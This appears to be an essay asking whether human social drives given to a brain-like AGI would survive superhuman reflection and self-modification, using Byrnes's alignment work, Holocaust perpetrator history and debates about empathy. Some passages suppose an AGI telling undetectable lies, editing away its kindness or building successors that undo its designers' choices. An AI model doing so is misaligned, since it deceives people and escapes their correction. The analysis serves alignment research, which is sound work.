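# The stability of human social instincts under superhuman reflection and self-modification

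## The question and the kind of mind it concerns

Most people care, at least somewhat, whether other people suffer. Upbringing and culture explain part of this, and inborn drives, like those behind hunger, seem to explain another part. Some AI safety researchers propose giving similar drives to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can figure things out and get things done in all the domains humans can. If the proposal worked, the AGI would care about people for roughly the same reasons people care about each other.

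Suppose a machine were successfully given human social instincts and then became much smarter than any human. Would it still care about others? It could examine its motives for longer and more clearly than anyone ever has, and because it would be software, it might also be able to change them. People who think hard about their values sometimes give some of them up. A clear enough thinker might give up compassion, or might keep it longer than almost any other value.

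Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, has developed the proposal over several years of online posts. In 2022 he described two broad paths to a safe AGI. In "controlled AGI", programmers choose the machine's goals and try to instill them. In "social-instinct AGI", they reverse-engineer the human social instincts, the innate drives behind compassion, pride, shame and norm-following. They then edit out the nastier ones, such as jealousy, and install the rest. Nobody would have written down the resulting machine's values, so confidence in it would come from understanding the process that formed them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) repeats his basic argument for looking to humans, which is that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too, and if people can't, the choice of design hardly matters.

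### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes is writing about "brain-like AGI", which would use the learning and motivation principles of the human brain. None exists. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026), he guesses that a superintelligent one is 5 to 25 years away, though he says it could be sooner or later. He distinguishes brain-like AGI from today's language models, which he thinks get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating people. On his account, a well-behaved chatbot is therefore poor evidence about how a brain-like AGI would behave.

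The design is a kind of model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what happens as good or bad, and the learner comes to favor whatever led to good scores. "Model-based" means the learner also builds a model of the world and uses it to predict an action's results before taking it. Byrnes thinks the brain runs some version of this that nobody has fully worked out.

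Byrnes's post *Two subsystems*, revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts out untrained, with outputs that are useless to a newborn, and learns everything it knows from experience. The Steering Subsystem is the remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies its contents. It produces goosebumps in the cold and alarm at the edge of a cliff, and it sends the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Those signals come from the innate drives, which make up the human reward function. Byrnes argues that the cortex runs vaguely similar learning algorithms in squirrels and humans, and that a squirrel ends up caring about buried nuts largely because its rewards differ.

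Whether care would last depends partly on the fact that the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to the concepts people think with. It contains nothing that corresponds to debt or soy sauce, and presumably nothing for human welfare. An innate drive has to work from cruder cues, such as a face or the sound of a voice, while the idea of a person whose life can go well or badly is in the learned part of the brain. Human compassion therefore depends on a connection between a fixed circuit and a picture of the world that keeps changing.

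The other feature is that intelligence doesn't require social instincts. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual drives. He also notes that MuZero, a game-playing program, would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero, and would never start pursuing justice. So programmers would have to put kindness in deliberately. It also seems to follow that an AGI could later lose its kindness without becoming less capable, which is a weakness in a safety plan that relies on that kindness.

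### From an innate drive to an adult value

In Byrnes (2024), *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he sketched a single circuit that he thinks underlies much of human social motivation. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the circuit's output by whether the brain is treating the other person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that other person is thinking about oneself. The two cases involving enemies produce pleasure in their suffering and an urge to pick fights. Byrnes would leave both out of an AGI, though he worries that removing a whole emotion might impair the machine's ability to simulate what people feel. The two cases involving friends are the ones he wants to keep:

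- **Sympathy Reward** is reward from believing that someone one regards as a friend feels good, and displeasure when they feel bad.
- **Approval Reward** is reward from believing that people one admires think well of one, and displeasure when they think badly.

An example shows how these might grow into adult values. A six-year-old girl's friend falls off a swing and starts to cry. The friend's face and the sound of crying set off the circuit, which sends a negative reward, and the girl feels bad. She helps her friend up, the crying stops, and the bad feeling goes away. Her learning algorithm credits whatever thought was active just before the reward changed, in this case something like "my friend is all right again". After enough such episodes, that thought becomes what Byrnes calls a desire, a learned concept that seems good to her as an end in itself.

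Twenty years later she hears that the same friend, now living abroad, has lost her job. She feels a pang even though she can't see her friend's face or hear any crying. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain generalizes both before and after it computes the reward, so a belief alone can trigger the real signal. He compares this to closing one's eyes after seeing a large spider, which doesn't take away the fear.

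When the friend at the swing looks up gratefully, the girl gets Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks this is why people who relieve someone's suffering often end up feeling better than they did before they noticed it, since sympathy alone would only return them to how they felt before. The girl can also get a little of this reward by imagining how she looks to people she admires. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) suggests that people may do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and traces pride to the habit. She comes to think of herself as someone who helps friends in trouble. If the people she admires value loyalty, she will follow that norm and get annoyed at people who break it.

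The same mechanism would have worked equally well if they had valued baggy jeans, one of Byrnes's own examples. Approval Reward attaches people to the standards of whoever they admire, and those standards need not be kind. In Byrnes's account, an acquired desire lasts only while it keeps tracking a real pattern in the reward function, and otherwise the brain unlearns it. If the drive under the woman's concern for her friend stopped working, he would expect the concern to fade too.

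### How well established the account is

All of this is a hypothesis about the brain, and much of it is untested. Byrnes (2022), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, cites rodent studies as clear evidence that small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can orchestrate innate social reactions, but he was still hoping to find the corresponding human circuits. Replying to comments on *Social drives 2*, he says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet found the neuron groups he expects to register "friend" and "enemy". He is also skeptical that psychology experiments could settle much, since he finds it easy to explain either result, and this makes the theory hard to refute. The theory is also still changing. In June 2026 he added a note to an older post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, telling readers that they probably shouldn't bother with it because his thinking had moved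 on.

Other researchers reject parts of Byrnes's account. Byrnes thinks evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would probably deny that the cortex starts from scratch. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, an article on the site Emotion Researcher, describes psychological machinery dedicated to acquiring, obeying and enforcing norms, whereas Byrnes thinks this behavior is a side effect of wanting approval. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy did not have to evolve as a special ability, because it arises naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward.

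On Millidge's view, an AGI would develop empathy as a by-product of learning. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains can attach different feelings to similar situations, just as a person can like feta and dislike tofu. If Byrnes is right, empathy that rested only on confusing someone else's pain with one's own would tend to fade as the learner got better at telling them apart, and would presumably fade fastest in a superhuman learner.

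The question about stability requires only the claim that human care depends partly on drives separable from general intelligence, which is weaker than the whole theory. Sociopathy is decent evidence for this weaker claim, regardless of what the hypothalamus turns out to contain.

### Three ways to stop caring

A mind of this kind could lose its concern for people because an argument changed what it endorsed, new concepts changed how it saw people, or it edited the drives behind that concern.

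In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes describes moral reasoning as thinking various thoughts and noticing that some seem good and others bad, largely because of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. This gives care some protection from argument, since an argument for indifference would have to appeal to a mind whose sense of what is appealing comes partly from sympathy. The protection is incomplete because the two drives can disagree. Sympathy Reward by itself favors putting unhappy people into machines that simulate a happy life, whether or not they consent, and Byrnes thinks people recoil from this mostly because of Approval Reward. An argument could therefore persuade someone by appealing to one drive, even if the other drive opposes its conclusion.

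New concepts could do damage even if every principle stayed the same. Sympathy Reward fires only when the brain registers a person, and Byrnes lists several ways for that to fail, such as attending to someone's deformities instead of their face, or viscerally seeing them as an automaton. Even ordinary people change whom or what they care about, as when someone reads a blog post about bees and starts or stops caring about them. A superintelligence might revise its picture of the world far more drastically, until "person" no longer referred to anything in it. Researchers call such a change an ontological shift. Byrnes quotes a 2012 remark by Wei Dai, another writer on these problems, that losing one's faith in God is a mild change of ontology compared with coming to see the world as made of microscopic particles. Byrnes suspects that armchair philosophy alone could cause severe shifts, in which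 case confining an AGI to a library would not prevent them.

People also have a motive to see others differently, because another person's suffering hurts, and they can stop the hurt either by helping or by ceasing to see the suffering. Byrnes says we need to explain why anyone keeps looking at a suffering friend, and part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate. A cleverer mind would presumably be better at inventing reasons to look away. It would also be better at spotting its own mistakes, which would threaten any kindness that depends on a mistake. Byrnes once attributed people's urge to share their enthusiasms to a mistaken assumption that others feel as they do. He now leans toward explaining it by a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which involves no false belief and which, he notes, would be more likely to survive high intelligence.

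Finally, the mind might edit its drives, by rewriting its own code or by building a successor with different code. Wireheading, or getting reward by acting directly on the reward mechanism, is one form this could take. People already do something similar with therapy and drugs. *Social drives 2* predicts that people will want to keep the motives they are proud of and remove those that feel like alien urges, and that social approval largely determines which are which. In a culture that admires solitary walks and finds reading embarrassing, a man who stays in bed with a novel will see his urge to read as a weakness. If the culture instead admired reading and found walks embarrassing, he would go for a walk and see his restlessness as the weakness. On this account, an AGI that took pride in its kindness would want to protect it, while one that had come to admire detachment might regard its sympathy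 as a flaw to fix.

### Reflective stability

Values are *reflectively stable* if their holder would keep them after thinking them through with the power to change them. Someone who has never examined her loyalty to her family hasn't shown that it is reflectively stable, and neither has someone who would gladly give it up but can't. Reflective stability is different from goal preservation, which is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals because it would serve them worse if its goals changed. Goal preservation might, however, be one cause of reflective stability.

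Stable values need not be good ones. Byrnes expects that an AGI with Sympathy Reward and no counterweight would ruthlessly maximize pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or by killing everyone and filling the universe with matter arranged to feel bliss. Such an AGI could reflect on its values indefinitely without wanting to change them. Unstable values can also change for the better, as when a bigot examines his prejudice and loses it. Whether reflection generally improves values is a separate question. It is central to proposals that would have an AI act on humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

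Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would counterbalance Sympathy Reward by making the AGI proud of respecting what people actually want. The AGI would then have a mixture of motives, and the balance between them could shift. He presents this worry as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist fears that an AGI that wanted both bliss and to follow social norms would gradually, perhaps without intending it, bend the norms toward bliss. The optimist replies that an AGI with foresight would notice the pattern and object to it. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but could well occur in practice. Some strength of Sympathy Reward should be useful without overriding the AGI's other motives, but nobody knows what that strength is.

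### Why humans are an uncertain guide

No brain-like AGI exists to study, so most of the available evidence about minds with human drives comes from humans. Byrnes himself warns against relying on it too heavily, because an AGI won't fall inside the human range in every respect. If it did, he wrote in 2022, one could look at how people behave and expect the same. It would probably not grow up in a human body, in a human community or at human speed, and its programmers would probably have copied only some of the relevant circuits. It might have ten times as many virtual neurons as a brain can hold. A safety argument would then need a detailed account of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, which he compared to a textbook nobody has written.

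Byrnes also sees no obvious connection between intelligence and kindness. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but Noether was, as far as he can tell, a thoroughly good person, while he has nothing but contempt for Shockley. Two examples don't establish much, but his more important point is that even a robust correlation among humans, in either direction, would be little evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

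An AGI would also be unusual in its power. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AGI might be able to devise lies that it knew nobody could ever detect, so imagining being caught would not deter it. But Byrnes dislikes the thought of being caught even in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, and he doesn't much mind annoying people when he is confident he's right. He takes this as a sign that pride in honesty is mostly what keeps him honest. He tentatively concludes that some virtuous motives can survive extreme imbalances of power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

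Byrnes has said less about self-modification. In a footnote to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he grants that an AGI could eventually undo its designers' choices by modifying itself or making successors. He thinks, however, that all his plans "would be reflectively stable, if they work at all", though he adds that he might be missing something and hadn't thought about it too carefully. The claim depends heavily on that condition, since if an AGI edited away its kindness, one could always say the plan hadn't worked. The closest he comes to a supporting argument is elsewhere in the post, after two dilemmas about updating values that he finds hard to escape. He suggests trusting the AGI to use its foresight to preserve the values that matter to it, which assumes that kindness would be among them. His own pessimist asks whether such a convoluted arrangement of drives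 could really survive an unprecedented capacity for self-modification, and the optimist answers only that there may be a more elegant design yet to be found.

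## Nazi perpetrators and the overriding of pity by ideology

An AGI could keep its sympathy and still harm people if it held principles that ranked above sympathy. Humans have done this. The German policemen sent to shoot Jews in occupied Poland had not been chosen for cruelty, and most of them killed even though many said afterwards that it had sickened them. They killed partly because of false beliefs about the victims, which a better-informed mind might have rejected, but also for reasons that had little to do with what they knew.

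### Himmler's speech at Posen

On 4 October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke to SS generals in Posen, now Poznań, Poland. He told them that an SS man must be decent and loyal to members of his own blood and to nobody else (Himmler, 1943, *Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*). If 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he said, he cared only whether the ditch was finished for Germany.

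Himmler then imagined an officer objecting that he couldn't make women and children dig the ditch, because it would kill them and that would be inhuman. Himmler would call this officer a murderer of his own blood, because without the ditch German soldiers, the sons of German mothers, would die. He wanted the officer to redirect his sympathy to those mothers and to see himself as betraying them when he pitied the Russians.

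Himmler also spoke about the murder of the Jews. The National WWII Museum's *The Exterminationist Mindset* points out that he began with the official euphemism, "evacuation", and a moment later said "extermination". He reminded the generals that most of them knew what it was to see 100 corpses lying together, or 500, or 1,000. He said that going through this and staying decent had made them hard. He complained that ordinary Germans could each name a Jew who was not like the others. Two days later he told Nazi Party district leaders that he hadn't felt justified in killing the men while letting their children grow up to take revenge. He called the killing the most difficult duty the SS had ever had.

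It is unclear how much pity Himmler felt himself. He needed the complicity of the men he was speaking to, and it suited him to describe mass murder as a sacrifice. The National WWII Museum finds no sympathy for the victims in the speech, only for the men who had killed them. The speech is better evidence of what he thought his officers needed to hear. He seems to have expected them to find the killing hard, and he offered them a way to be proud of that.

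### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) reconstructs one unit's part in the killing. On 13 July 1942 Reserve Police Battalion 101 entered the Polish village of Józefów. Its roughly 500 men were mostly middle-aged, working-class reservists from Hamburg, and had been in Poland for less than three weeks. According to the Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101*, their commander, Major Trapp, had orders to send the men of working age to labor camps and to have everyone else shot on the spot. Trapp wept as he passed on the order, and told his men that anyone who wasn't up to it could stay out.

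The Holocaust Chronicle reports that about a dozen men accepted the offer. The battalion went on to shoot some 1,500 people that day, though others dropped out after they had started or found ways to avoid shooting. In the book's concluding chapter, which The Montréal Review printed in 2024, Browning estimates that perhaps 90 percent of the men, and certainly at least 80 percent, became killers.

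Browning writes that almost all of the men were horrified and disgusted, at least at first. Captain Hoffmann, one of the company commanders, had stomach cramps, which Browning thinks the killings helped cause, and hid them to keep his command. Killing got easier with repetition, and some men who had been appalled at Józefów later volunteered for firing squads. By the end of 1943, the battalion and other police units had shot 38,000 Jews and helped deport another 45,000 to the Treblinka death camp.

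Browning rejects the excuse that the men had no choice. He says that in over four decades of postwar trials, no defendant or defense attorney had documented a single case in which someone who refused to kill unarmed civilians suffered the dire punishment that killers said they feared. In this battalion, Trapp openly protected men who refused. Browning also doubts that formal indoctrination explains much. The Order Police issued some 200 weekly ideological circulars between 1940 and 1944, and only two items dealt entirely with Jews. None of the surviving material prepared policemen to shoot women and children, though years of general propaganda had encouraged contempt for the victims.

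Conformity seems more important to him. A man who stepped out left the unpleasant work of killing to his comrades, and he risked isolation in a foreign country where he had nobody else to turn to. He also seemed to be reproaching the others. Most of the men who refused therefore said they were too weak to kill, and avoided suggesting that they were too good to. They thereby accepted their comrades' view that being able to kill was a strength.

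In Byrnes's terms, Approval Reward had outweighed Sympathy Reward. The men wanted the approval of other policemen, who valued toughness. A designer who relied on Approval Reward to restrain an AGI's sympathy would have to worry a great deal about whom the AGI came to admire.

### Goldhagen's rival reading

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what the men told investigators long afterwards. Because they were under investigation, they had an obvious reason to say that killing had disgusted them. Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators* dates the Hamburg prosecutors' investigation of the battalion to 1962, twenty years after Józefów, and the trial of fourteen members to 1967.

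Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist, discards such testimony unless other evidence supports it, and he thinks the struggle Browning is explaining mostly didn't take place. He argues that most Germans already believed Jews were a powerful and malevolent people whom Germany had to get rid of, and that the killers thought the killing was just because they shared this belief. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) records the museum symposium where both men set out their positions.

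Goldhagen cites a member of Battalion 101 who said that so many men volunteered for firing squads, at Józefów and later, that some had to stay behind. Other men ordered photographs of the killing operations as keepsakes. Goldhagen's most striking case is a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over the three-week march, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who set out with them. Obedience can't explain these killings because the guards had been ordered to stop, and ordinary callousness wouldn't have led them to kill only Jews.

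Goldhagen also has a good objection to the peer pressure explanation. Comrades can only press a man to kill if they approve of killing, or at least seem to. Browning replies that many of the men were thinking about themselves and hardly about the victims. Asked why he hadn't accepted Trapp's offer, one policeman answered that he had thought he could master the situation, and that the Jews wouldn't have escaped even if he had accepted.

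Some of Browning's evidence concerns people whom Goldhagen's theory doesn't cover. In January 1943 a group of German reserve policemen on their way to the cinema heard that a Pole had shot a colleague. They shot twelve to fifteen elderly villagers, mostly women, in reprisal and then went on to the film. Fourteen young men from Luxembourg also served in Battalion 101. They had grown up outside German culture, and one German witness said that the Luxembourgers in his company took part in every action. Two of them later published memoirs that list their acts of disobedience in detail but never mention Jews. Browning infers that they killed like the rest, because they would surely have claimed credit for refusing. This inference is reasonable, but it rests largely on what the memoirs leave out.

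The best evidence of reluctance comes from witnesses with little reason to invent it. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter in a German police station in Mir, in what is now Belarus. Three of its thirteen Germans consistently stayed away from anti-Jewish operations, and nobody bothered them. Rufeisen had the impression that the others thought of killing Jews, but not of fighting partisans, as dirty. One member of Battalion 101, Franz K., first told investigators that he remembered almost nothing. Two days later he came back without a summons, saying he wanted to unburden his conscience. He said he had deliberately missed his fourth victim, run into the woods and vomited.

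The disagreement matters for AGI because the two historians describe different failures. In Goldhagen's account, the killers acted on a grossly false picture of the world and felt little pity to override. In Browning's, many felt pity and acted against it, which is more worrying because correcting their picture of the world might not have stopped them. The battalion probably contained both kinds of men. Browning describes a core of increasingly eager killers, a larger group who killed when assigned to but didn't seek opportunities to, and a small group who refused or avoided killing.

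### Bennett on sympathy and bad morality

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974) treats Himmler's case as a problem about how feelings and principles should influence each other. He uses "sympathy" for every sort of fellow-feeling, including pity and reluctance to cause someone misfortune, and stresses that such a feeling isn't a judgment about what one ought to do. By a "bad morality" he means one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he expects his readers to agree about his examples.

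In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has learned the morality of rural Missouri, so he believes he is robbing Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says white. Huck concludes that he has been weak and done wrong. Bennett points out that every reason Huck can think of favors turning Jim in, and that he has only a feeling against it.

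Himmler, as Bennett reads him, had the same sort of conflict, but his ideology overrode his pity. He wanted his men neither to become heartless ruffians nor to break down. Bennett takes his praise of them for staying decent to mean that he admired those who kept their human sympathies and killed in spite of them. Bennett adds that Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a psychic division. But Himmler had told the same audience that decency was owed only to people of German blood. He may have meant only that his men hadn't started to mistreat one another, in which case the speech is little evidence of pity for Jews.

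The third example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century New England theologian, in whom Bennett finds no conflict. Edwards argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. Because God is infinitely excellent, he reasoned, any crime against God is infinitely bad and deserves an eternity in hell. He believed the saints in heaven will hear the damned scream and rejoice, partly because the contrast makes their own happiness more vivid. They will feel no pity, since they will know that God feels none. Bennett considers this morality worse than Himmler's.

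Bennett recommends testing one's principles against one's sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but what he saw there made him almost a pacifist, because he could no longer accept the principle that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. A mother should let a doctor examine her sick child even if the child screams at the sight of the doctor. Principles also help people behave well when they are too angry or depressed to feel much sympathy.

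James Montmarquet objects that Huck deserves no praise for helping Jim, since Huck never believed he should. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Bennett against this objection. For AGI safety, whether Huck would do it again matters more than whether he deserves praise. Huck considers his sympathy a weakness, and if he could rewrite his own motives, he might have removed it. In the novel he instead gives up on morality and decides to do whatever comes handiest, which works out well only because he happens to be kind.

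It is hard to say from these examples whether intelligence helps. Bennett thinks Huck's basic trouble is that he can't or won't reason abstractly. Huck never considers that nobody can own a person, so helping Jim isn't theft. A cleverer Huck might have seen this, and his principles would then have agreed with his feelings. But Edwards was an outstanding philosopher, and he used his ability to argue that infinite torture was fair.

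### Moral disengagement

Many perpetrators avoided the conflict that Bennett describes by finding ways not to blame themselves. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this *moral disengagement* and listed eight mental mechanisms behind it, all of which have examples in the Nazi case.

Some ways of overriding pity make the act look better. Moral justification presents harm as a service to something worthy, as when Himmler told the generals that they had killed out of love for their people. Euphemistic labeling gives the act a mild name, such as "evacuation". Advantageous comparison sets it beside something that seems worse, as when Trapp reminded his men at Józefów that Allied bombs were falling on German women and children.

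People can also play down their own part. They displace responsibility onto an authority, as Trapp did when he said the orders came from the highest quarter. They diffuse it by dividing the work. After Józefów, the battalion often rounded people up and left the killing to specialist shooters or the staff at Treblinka, and Browning found that the men then felt almost no responsibility. People also ignore or minimize the consequences, like the policeman who said that the Jews wouldn't have escaped even if he hadn't taken part.

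Bandura's other two mechanisms are blaming victims and dehumanizing them. A policeman whom Goldhagen quotes had believed that Jews were to blame for Germany's decline after the First World War. Another killer said that he and his comrades had not acknowledged Jews as human beings.

Experiments support the idea that distance from a victim makes harm easier. In the 1960s Stanley Milgram had a scientist order volunteers to give an actor what they believed were real and increasingly severe electric shocks. Browning reports that two-thirds obeyed to the end when they could hear the victim. Obedience fell to 40 percent when they could also see him, and to 30 percent when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. Nearly everyone went along when they only did a subsidiary task and someone else gave the shocks. Milgram's volunteers were told the shocks would do no permanent damage, so the percentages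 can't be applied to a massacre, but the direction of the effect matches what happened in the battalion.

It is less clear that moral disengagement caused the killing. Most of the statements above date from after the war, when the men needed excuses. Milgram noticed that his subjects preferred to say they had obeyed authority and denied that they had conformed, because only obedience seemed to absolve them. At Józefów the men shot people at point-blank range with almost no time to prepare, and Browning thinks their brutalization was mainly an effect of the killing. Some of the eight mechanisms may mostly have helped the men carry on the next day.

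### Whether the killers saw their victims as people

If compassion depends on seeing someone as a person, a killer who dehumanized his victims would have had no compassion to override. The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanization, likening people to animals and likening them to machines. Himmler's phrase for the Slavs, "human animals", belongs to the first form, and Byrnes's example of someone who viscerally sees another person as an automaton belongs to the second.

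But Nazi hatred often depended on attributing distinctly human qualities to Jews. Another psychologist, Harriet Over, objects to dehumanization theories in general on similar grounds, since propaganda that compares a group to vermin also tends to accuse it of crimes and treachery. Himmler justified killing children by saying that they would grow up to seek revenge, which is not something people fear from animals. Goldhagen describes German soldiers who were polite to the people of a Polish town until they learned that most of them were Jews. The soldiers then made them polish boots, and beat them for being slow to tip their hats. Humiliating them would have given the soldiers little satisfaction if they had sincerely regarded them as beasts.

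Alan Fiske and Tage Rai go further and argue that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it usually feel it is right or even required. Himmler's speeches fit this view well, as does Goldhagen's remark that hardly anyone supposes the killers in Rwanda or Cambodia thought they were doing wrong. The reluctant men at Józefów fit it less well, unless loyalty to one's comrades counts as a moral motive. If Fiske and Rai are even partly right, an AGI that fully understood that humans are people with feelings could still harm them.

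*Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail, so Byrnes's account doesn't require killers to hold one consistent view of their victims. Someone may not think about the other person at all, or may think about them without registering them as a person. They may see the other person as an enemy, or as too unimportant to matter much, as Himmler saw the women digging his ditch. Or they may believe the other person is fine. The word "evacuation" presumably helped some Germans at home believe this.

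People have a motive to stop caring about others, because not caring is a relief. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* Byrnes says that people are constantly deciding, without quite noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, and that the decision depends largely on which feels better. This would explain why the policemen's horror faded as they went on killing, but so would ordinary habituation, and it is hard to tell from the historical record which explanation is right.

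Byrnes thinks that pride in being compassionate can keep people looking at suffering, as can love, and anxiety can hold their attention against their will. Himmler used pride differently. He told his generals to remember the corpses and admire themselves for having endured the sight, so that the unpleasant feeling became proof of their strength. A man who accepted this could go on feeling some pity indefinitely without it ever stopping him.

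### What greater intelligence would correct

The factual beliefs ought to be the easiest part to correct. Jews hadn't caused Germany's decline, and the women and children of Józefów weren't waging war on anyone. Goldhagen quotes a perpetrator who realized after the war that it had all been a lie. A more careful reasoner might have realized this much sooner. Himmler was annoyed by Germans who each knew one good Jew. These Germans had evidence against the doctrine, but they treated it as an exception. Taken together, those exceptions should have counted heavily against the doctrine.

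Greater insight might also have weakened the pressure to conform. If almost all the men at Józefów were horrified, each was conforming partly because he wrongly thought the others approved of the killing. Someone better at reading people would have known they didn't. In one of Milgram's variations, a group of actors refused to continue and 90 percent of the real subjects then stopped too, so a few open refusals might have changed a great deal. Such insight would help less in a unit whose men really did approve.

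Himmler's moral premise, that only people of German blood mattered in themselves, is harder to correct. He had already pictured the Russian women collapsing, so more information about their suffering wouldn't have contradicted anything he believed. Some philosophers think sufficiently good reasoning would expose such a premise as arbitrary, and others think it could survive any amount of reasoning. Edwards's case suggests that a brilliant person can at least spend a lifetime elaborating a terrible premise without coming to doubt it. The men of Battalion 101 had grown up before the Nazis took power and, as Browning says, knew perfectly well what the earlier moral norms were.

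Greater intelligence does not necessarily weaken the motive to look away. A mind that could catch its own evasions would still need a reason to do so. Wanting to be compassionate could be one, as long as the mind still took pride in compassion.

Bennett's test likewise works only if people treat a pang of pity as possible evidence that a principle is wrong. Owen treated his pity this way, but Himmler took his officers' distress as a measure of how hard their duty was. It isn't obvious that being more intelligent would have changed his mind.

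## The philosophical case against empathy

Bennett wanted people to test their principles against their sympathies. Later writers, including the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Peter Singer, recommend the opposite. They start from a principle that hardly anyone would call a bad morality, roughly that everyone's suffering matters equally, and find that their own sympathies don't match it. They conclude that people should rely on empathy much less when deciding how to treat strangers.

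These critics are humane people who examined a social instinct at length and partly rejected it, so their case is some evidence about how reflection affects care. None of them stopped caring about others. It is less clear whether their argument counts only against empathy, or whether it also counts against caring about others and they stopped following it at a point that suited them.

### The argument

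Most people think the world needs more empathy. *Baby seals, vaccine refuseniks and the trouble with empathy* (Singer, 2016) gives the example of Barack Obama, who said this to a young girl soon after he was elected president. Critics of empathy use the word in a fairly specific sense. Bloom's essay *Against Empathy* (2014), later expanded into a book, uses it to mean feeling another person's pain, as distinct from "cognitive" empathy, which is working out what someone thinks or wants without sharing any feeling. Prinz's paper of the same title (2011) defines it as feeling an emotion that we take another person to have.

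Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. People feel more empathy for those who are nearby, who resemble them, or whom they can picture as individuals.
2. Empathy hardly responds to numbers, so a thousand victims don't move people a thousand times as much as one, and may move them less.
3. None of this affects how much anyone's suffering matters.
4. A fair mind shouldn't let its decisions depend on things that don't matter.
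5. So a fair mind shouldn't let empathy decide whom it helps.

The first two premises are empirical. For similarity, Prinz cites a brain-imaging experiment in which white participants responded more to white people's pain than to Chinese people's, and Chinese participants did the reverse. For numbers, *Compassion Fade* (2014) describes an experiment in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to help pay for treating either one sick child or eight. The total cost was the same, but people tended to feel more distress and compassion for the single child. Prinz adds that empathy is easy to manipulate, since jurors give harsher sentences when victims are visibly emotional.

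People who think we owe more to those close to us will reject the third premise. Bloom and Prinz partly agree with them. In New Yorker articles quoted by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, Bloom says nobody would deny that parents should feel empathy for their children. He objects mainly to using empathy as a guide to policy. Prinz thinks that favoring friends may be right, but that empathy turns favoritism into prejudice.

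An experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995 shows the conflict. Participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her ahead of other children, some of whom were needier or had waited longer. When the experimenters asked participants to stay objective while listening, about a third moved her up. When they asked participants to imagine how Sheri felt, nearly three-quarters did.

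In another experiment in the same paper, participants who showed this kind of favoritism agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral. Like Huck Finn, they acted on a feeling against what they believed was right, but here most readers will agree with the principle. Anyone who thinks Huck's case shows that feelings are a better guide than principles has to explain why Sheri's case is different.

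### Why Bloom keeps compassion

Bloom recommends relying on compassion. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes his description of it as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others". Prinz calls something similar "concern" and uses the example of a drug addict taking another hit to show how it differs from empathy. Someone who empathized with the addict would share the euphoria, while someone who was concerned would worry.

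Bloom treats compassion differently from empathy for several reasons. Compassion doesn't require sharing anyone's feelings, so in principle it can extend to people one will never meet. He also argues that sharing others' pain wears people out, and cites studies of compassion training as evidence that concern without shared pain does not. Finally, he needs to keep some motive for helping, because someone who gave up empathy and put nothing in its place might agree that distant children matter equally and still do nothing for them.

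Much of the evidence against empathy seems to count against compassion as well. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson says he studies an emotion directed at the other person, such as sympathy, compassion or tenderness. That is much closer to what Bloom wants to keep than to what he wants to give up. Prinz notices this problem in *Is empathy necessary for morality* (2011), and says "concern" might be a better name for Batson's construct. If so, people treated the other children unfairly largely out of concern for Sheri. *Compassion Fade* likewise found that feeling and giving were greatest for a single child.

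Bloom could reply that compassion is easier to steer even if it starts out biased. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim and needs its own evidence. Prinz says concern isn't "held hostage to similarity and proximity", but he doesn't argue for this in any detail and suggests that readers work it out as homework.

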